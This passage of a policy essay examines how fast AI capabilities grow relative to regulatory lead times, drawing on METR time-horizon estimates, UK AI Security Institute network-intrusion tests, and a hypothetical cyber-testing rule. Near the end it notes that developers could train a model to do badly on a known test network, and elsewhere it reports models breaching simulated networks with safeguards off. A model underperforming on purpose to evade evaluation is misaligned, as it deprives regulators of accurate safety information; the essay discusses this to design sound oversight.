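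The Chinese government did not publish the comments, so outsiders cannot match them to changes in the draft. Officials also had economic reasons to soften the draft even without any comments, because Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The case still shows that a government can consult, make substantial changes and apply a rule within about four months. But the Chinese government faced far fewer checks than its American or European counterparts, since no court was likely to strike down the measures for ignoring an objection.

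### How to tell whether a change improved a rule

Draft comparisons can provide good evidence of influence, especially when the drafters say whose comments led to a change. Like the studies of US comments, they can't show that the change was right. The first draft of the EU Code, for example, required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Some participants warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into a model's risks, and the drafters removed the requirement. The change protected safety research if that warning was correct, but if not, companies can now show the regulator a more flattering report than the one they rely on.

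The AI Office could use its new power to demand documents on a few randomly selected models and compare the internal reports with the official ones. It could then interview safety staff to find out whether lawyers had discouraged them from writing down bad news.

The value of external evaluation can also be tested. Suppose twelve models are exempt from outside testing because their providers call them "similarly safe", and three of them have a serious flaw that the provider missed. If the AI Office had outsiders test four of the twelve at random, the sample would have about a 75 percent chance of including at least one of the flawed models. Repeating such checks over several years would show whether the exemption is too generous. It would also help to have outsiders test some models that the provider has tested fully, since outside testing adds little if it never finds anything new.

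Authors and publishers could test the copyright rules without official help. A website owner could put invented phrases on pages that robots.txt tells crawlers to avoid, record which crawlers visit, and later check whether new models can complete the phrases. If a model completes them but its developer's crawlers never visited, the text may have come from a supplier. That would be evidence that dropping the duty to check purchased datasets caused harm. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because models don't memorise everything they train on and a crawler can hide its identity.

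To assess the list of risks, researchers could collect serious incidents involving advanced models and ask lawyers what each draft would have required the provider to do beforehand. The lawyers shouldn't know which draft became law. If the first draft would have made providers look for many harms that the final Code let them ignore, narrowing the list was probably a mistake. Hindsight would make some incidents look easier to foresee than they were, so the researchers should also include cases where a suspected risk never caused harm. Otherwise the longest list would always look best, because the comparison would leave out the effort of searching for harms that never happened.

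## Applying the evidence to rules for advancing AI capabilities

Almost eight months passed between the first draft of the EU's Code and the final text, and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year after that. How much this delay matters depends on how quickly the models improve in the meantime.

### How far a capability grows before a rule binds

If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lead time of L months. Over the sixteen months that the EU added for hiring and credit systems, a capability that doubles every four months grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every eight months grows 4-fold.

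| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 4.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |

Rule-makers can also use the formula to calculate a deadline from a chosen level of capability. If officials want a duty to apply before models become ten times as capable as today's on some measure, they have to allow for about 3.3 doublings. That gives them about 13 months if capability doubles every four months and about 27 if it doubles every eight.

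The best-known doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's plot at four months and reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in the November 2026 update.

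The figure is fairly robust as a description of METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But because the growth is exponential, a 10 percent error in a doubling time of about four months turns 16-fold growth over sixteen months into anything from 12-fold to 22-fold.

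Equal multiples of task length also don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship is steadier for longer tasks, so this is more of a problem for the early part of the trend than for current models.

The larger problem is METR's choice of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can score, and models do worse on messier work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the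 group's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80 percent success, extrapolations from METR's data gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI had found in its own work.

A four-month doubling time would therefore be a poor basis for a rule on AI in hiring or medicine. It is more relevant to a rule on hacking, where success is easy to check.

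### Signs that progress is speeding up

Doubling times can change while officials are writing a rule. In November 2026 METR used an index of benchmark scores to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

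If a capability used to double every eight months, a 2-fold speed-up would shorten that to four months, and the capability would grow 16-fold in sixteen months instead of 4-fold. With a 1.4-fold speed-up, it would grow about 7-fold. These figures are only illustrations, because the index doesn't measure time horizons, but they show that a lead time that was reasonable when officials proposed it may be too long by the time they adopt it.

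Forecasters can't reliably correct for this. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

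In cybersecurity, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models beat its hardest network in every completed run. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

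AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attack, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same to a well-run company. It also doesn't give a doubling time. But the two announcements were only about eight months apart. If an agency had proposed a testing rule in April, taken comments for 60 days, adopted it in September and allowed a one-year lead time, the rule would still be nine months from taking effect.

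### A timetable for a hypothetical cyber-testing rule

Suppose an agency can legally require AI developers to test their models for dangerous cyber capabilities, such as breaking into a company network without help, and report the results. The timetable below is invented. "Evidence" means at least one study or case in the earlier sections supports the choice, however weakly. "Theory" means only a model or an argument supports it, and "neither" means the choice is a guess.

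| Date | Step | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2027 | The agency publishes the exact draft wording and the report forms | Evidence |
| 15 March 2027 | Comments close after six weeks | Neither, as to the length |
| 1 May 2027 | The agency adopts the rule | |
| 1 June 2027 | Developers must announce large training runs and report serious incidents | Theory |
| 1 August 2027 | Developers must test new models by their own methods before release, and report results and methods | Theory |
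| 1 November 2027 | The agency publishes a draft testing standard and reopens comments for 30 days | Evidence for reopening, neither for the length |
| 1 January 2028 | The agency publishes the final standard | Neither |
| 1 April 2028 | The standard binds, and fines for inadequate tests begin | Evidence for a lighter first phase, neither for its length |
| Each October and April after that | Any revised standard takes effect | Theory |

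Notification and incident reports can start within a month because they need no technical standard. A developer can fill in a form with its name, the computing power it plans to use and the expected release date. Incident reports need a short definition of an incident, covering events such as the theft of a model's weights or an attack that used the model. Some reports will be useless, but the agency can easily drop a question, and the duties worth introducing early are those that are easy to correct. Nobody has shown that such reports reduce harm.

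In August, developers would start testing with whatever methods they have. The results won't be comparable, and a developer with a weak test will look safer than one with a demanding test, so the agency shouldn't publish rankings or treat a report as approval. But the agency would see the available methods before it writes a standard. The US audit board improved its standard only after two rounds of audits, and under this timetable the agency would try to learn a similar lesson in three months.

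The order also reduces how far models advance before anyone has to test them. A capability that doubles every four months grows 1.7-fold between adoption and the first tests. It would grow almost 7-fold if developers had no duty to test until the standard applied, eleven months after adoption.

The standard has a fixed deadline. If the agency misses it, developers keep testing by their own methods, but the results are harder to compare. Only theory supports this arrangement, and its weakness is that developers who prefer their own methods have a reason to delay the standard. The EU had no such fallback for its duties on high-risk AI systems.

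Three months between the final standard and its application is the least comfortable choice in the table. American companies had five months with the final audit standard under Section 404, and that was clearly too short. But leading AI developers already test their models for hacking skills, and METR says one of its own evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks. A small developer that has never run such tests would struggle, so the agency could offer to test that developer's first model.

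Fines for concealing an incident or filing a false report would apply from June 2027. Until April 2028, the agency would respond to an honest but inadequate test only by sending a correction. Truckers committed fewer violations during a similar period of light enforcement. From the start, the agency should also repeat the tests on a few randomly chosen models. New York's reliance on complaints is good evidence for doing so.

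The agency would reopen comments outside the schedule in two cases. The first is when a model beats the hardest official test in most runs. That test can then no longer separate dangerous models from very dangerous ones, so the agency would ask for replacements within two weeks. The second is an emergency, when the agency could change the standard at once, but the change would lapse after six months unless the agency had answered the comments. This expiry date is meant to address US agencies' record of leaving such comments unanswered, but it is untested.

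### What should trigger a duty

A date is the simplest trigger for a rule, and firms can plan around it, but it stays the same regardless of what models can do by then.

Computing power is a better way to decide who must test, and both the EU and California use it. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the agency can check the figure against the developer's data centre records. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic, so models can improve faster than a computing threshold would suggest.

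A measured capability is the trigger closest to the harm, but somebody has to run the test before anyone knows whether the duty applies, and the result may sit right on the line. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a legal duty began at exactly 2, whoever chose the indicator would largely decide whether the duty applied.

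Capabilities can also jump past a trigger. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never beat AISI's hardest network, while the two newer models beat it in every completed run. An agency whose only trigger was a model beating that network would have received no advance warning. It would do better to set triggers on several networks of increasing difficulty, with the first well below the level that worries officials.

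Combining the triggers makes sense for the hypothetical rule and is supported by theory. Computing power would determine which developers have to test, and a model that beats a mid-level network would then need outside testers and stronger protection for its weights. Developers that want to publish a model's weights would have to run at least a short screening test, however little computing power they used. The exact thresholds would be guesses at first, which is another reason to reopen comments after the first reports.

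### Where the comparison with fintech and trucking fails

The trucking studies drew on thousands of carriers, and research on Section 404 drew on hundreds of companies near a threshold, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced models. Suppose there are eight, and the agency randomly selects four to start testing their models a year early. Even if all four had better safety records than all of the others, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of that happening by luck alone. If two or three developers didn't fit the pattern, the result would mean very little. The four developers with later deadlines could also release untested models during the extra year.

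An agency can get more evidence by comparing models and tests instead of firms, for instance by choosing at random which models outsiders re-test. Because there are few developers, it could also assign a specialist to each one, which no trucking regulator could afford, though the specialist might come to share the developer's views.

Fintech sandboxes limit harm with refunds, small customer numbers and exit plans. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly admit a few users first and cut off access if something goes wrong. That doesn't work once the weights are public, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites the institute's July estimate that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released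 in November, matched a closed model from June on three networks.

Even weekly counts of truck crashes were too noisy to settle whether electronic logging reduced crashes. Officials can't wait for a similar count of catastrophic cyberattacks, so they have to rely on tests, near misses and smaller incidents. Nobody knows how well these predict the largest harms.

The most serious difference is that much of the evidence outsiders would need to judge an advanced model stays inside the company that built it. By contrast, a roadside inspector can see whether a truck has a logging device, and a fintech customer who loses money can complain. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic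 in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, because publishing research secrets could worsen the problem the rule is meant to address. But readers can't check whether each redaction was necessary. And because access is voluntary, the company can end it, which gives outside reviewers a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

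Confidential evidence can also be weak, and secrecy makes that harder for outsiders to notice. In May, METR (2026), which had private access, judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions.

The hypothetical rule should therefore give the agency the full test logs and the internal version of every risk report. Developers could redact only the public version and would have to give a reason for each cut. A second official body with its own access should review a sample, because the agency could miss problems in material the public can't see. New York's Comptroller found possible breaches that the enforcing department had missed.

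### Binding rules now or resilience first

The case for acting early is strongest for hacking. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". If so, a rule with a two-year lead time would probably rest on outdated assumptions by the time it took effect.

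In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view of how AI changes society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will be slower because they depend on how fast people and organisations adapt. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected one. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

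Their view supports a case for waiting before governments impose expensive duties on developers, though they don't argue against testing rules. If safety depends mostly on hospitals and power companies fixing their systems, a rule about models may take up officials' time without protecting much. A badly chosen test could also give people false reassurance, and a rule written now would favour the large developers that already have testing teams.

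Their strongest evidence for slower change is the gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can score and on open-ended ones. In their group's first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. That gap is less reassuring about hacking, because a computer can check whether a program got into a network. Criminals also face organisational bottlenecks, such as moving stolen money, although a group that only wants to cause damage faces fewer.

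The two approaches also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a hospital group needs twelve months to replace its vulnerable systems. If the agency learns what a closed model can do on its release date, and downloadable models catch up four to seven months later, a prompt warning gives the hospitals between a third and a little over half of the time they need. Without a duty to report, the developer decides whether to give a warning. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, came out on the same day as AISI's results and called for a response from all organisations, not just AI companies.

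The evidence favours starting early with testing and reporting, which are easy to correct and also help defenders. The evidence for early rules that block releases or require licences is much weaker. Mistakes in those rules would do more harm, and regulators have little experience of what the rules would catch. An agency can reasonably wait for the first year of test reports before deciding on them, if it sets the date of that decision in advance. The case for waiting is weaker for published model weights, because weights released during that year can't be recalled.

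### Whether frequent revision makes rules unpredictable

Developers could object that they cannot plan for a standard that changes every six months. Retesting costs money, and a small firm may give up if it expects the requirements to change before it finishes. The same problem appeared in the worked example about postponement, where firms had less reason to prepare because legislators might reopen the text.

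How predictable a regularly revised rule is for developers depends on which parts change. Under a hypothetical rule, the definitions of who must test and what they must report would stay the same unless the agency held a full consultation. The agency would revise only the testing standard on a regular schedule, with three months' notice. A developer that had already started its final tests would have up to three months to finish them under the old version. It would then know its duties for each release, even if it didn't know what the standard would require two years later.

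A fixed standard isn't necessarily easier to plan for. Officials kept moving Section 404's compliance date for small companies without any schedule. And if models' hacking skills double every four months, a test left unchanged for a year will be applied to models eight times as capable as those it was designed for. Revising the test every six months would cut that to just under three times. Developers would soon expect emergency changes to a test left unchanged for a year, and those are harder to plan for than scheduled ones.

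The agency should also keep its test networks secret, while publishing its method and the pass mark. If developers know exactly which network the agency will use, they can train a model to do badly on that network, or fix only the weaknesses found there.

Even when the dates are fixed, each regular revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Most of the Environmental Protection Agency's revisions to its chemical-test rules recorded deals with manufacturers. AI developers would be in a similar position, with few opponents who understand the tests. The agency setting the AI standard should print the old and new wording side by side, name the evidence for each change, and pay independent testers to comment on it. Except in an emergency, it should leave each part of the standard unchanged until it finds someone outside the industry who can judge the proposed change.
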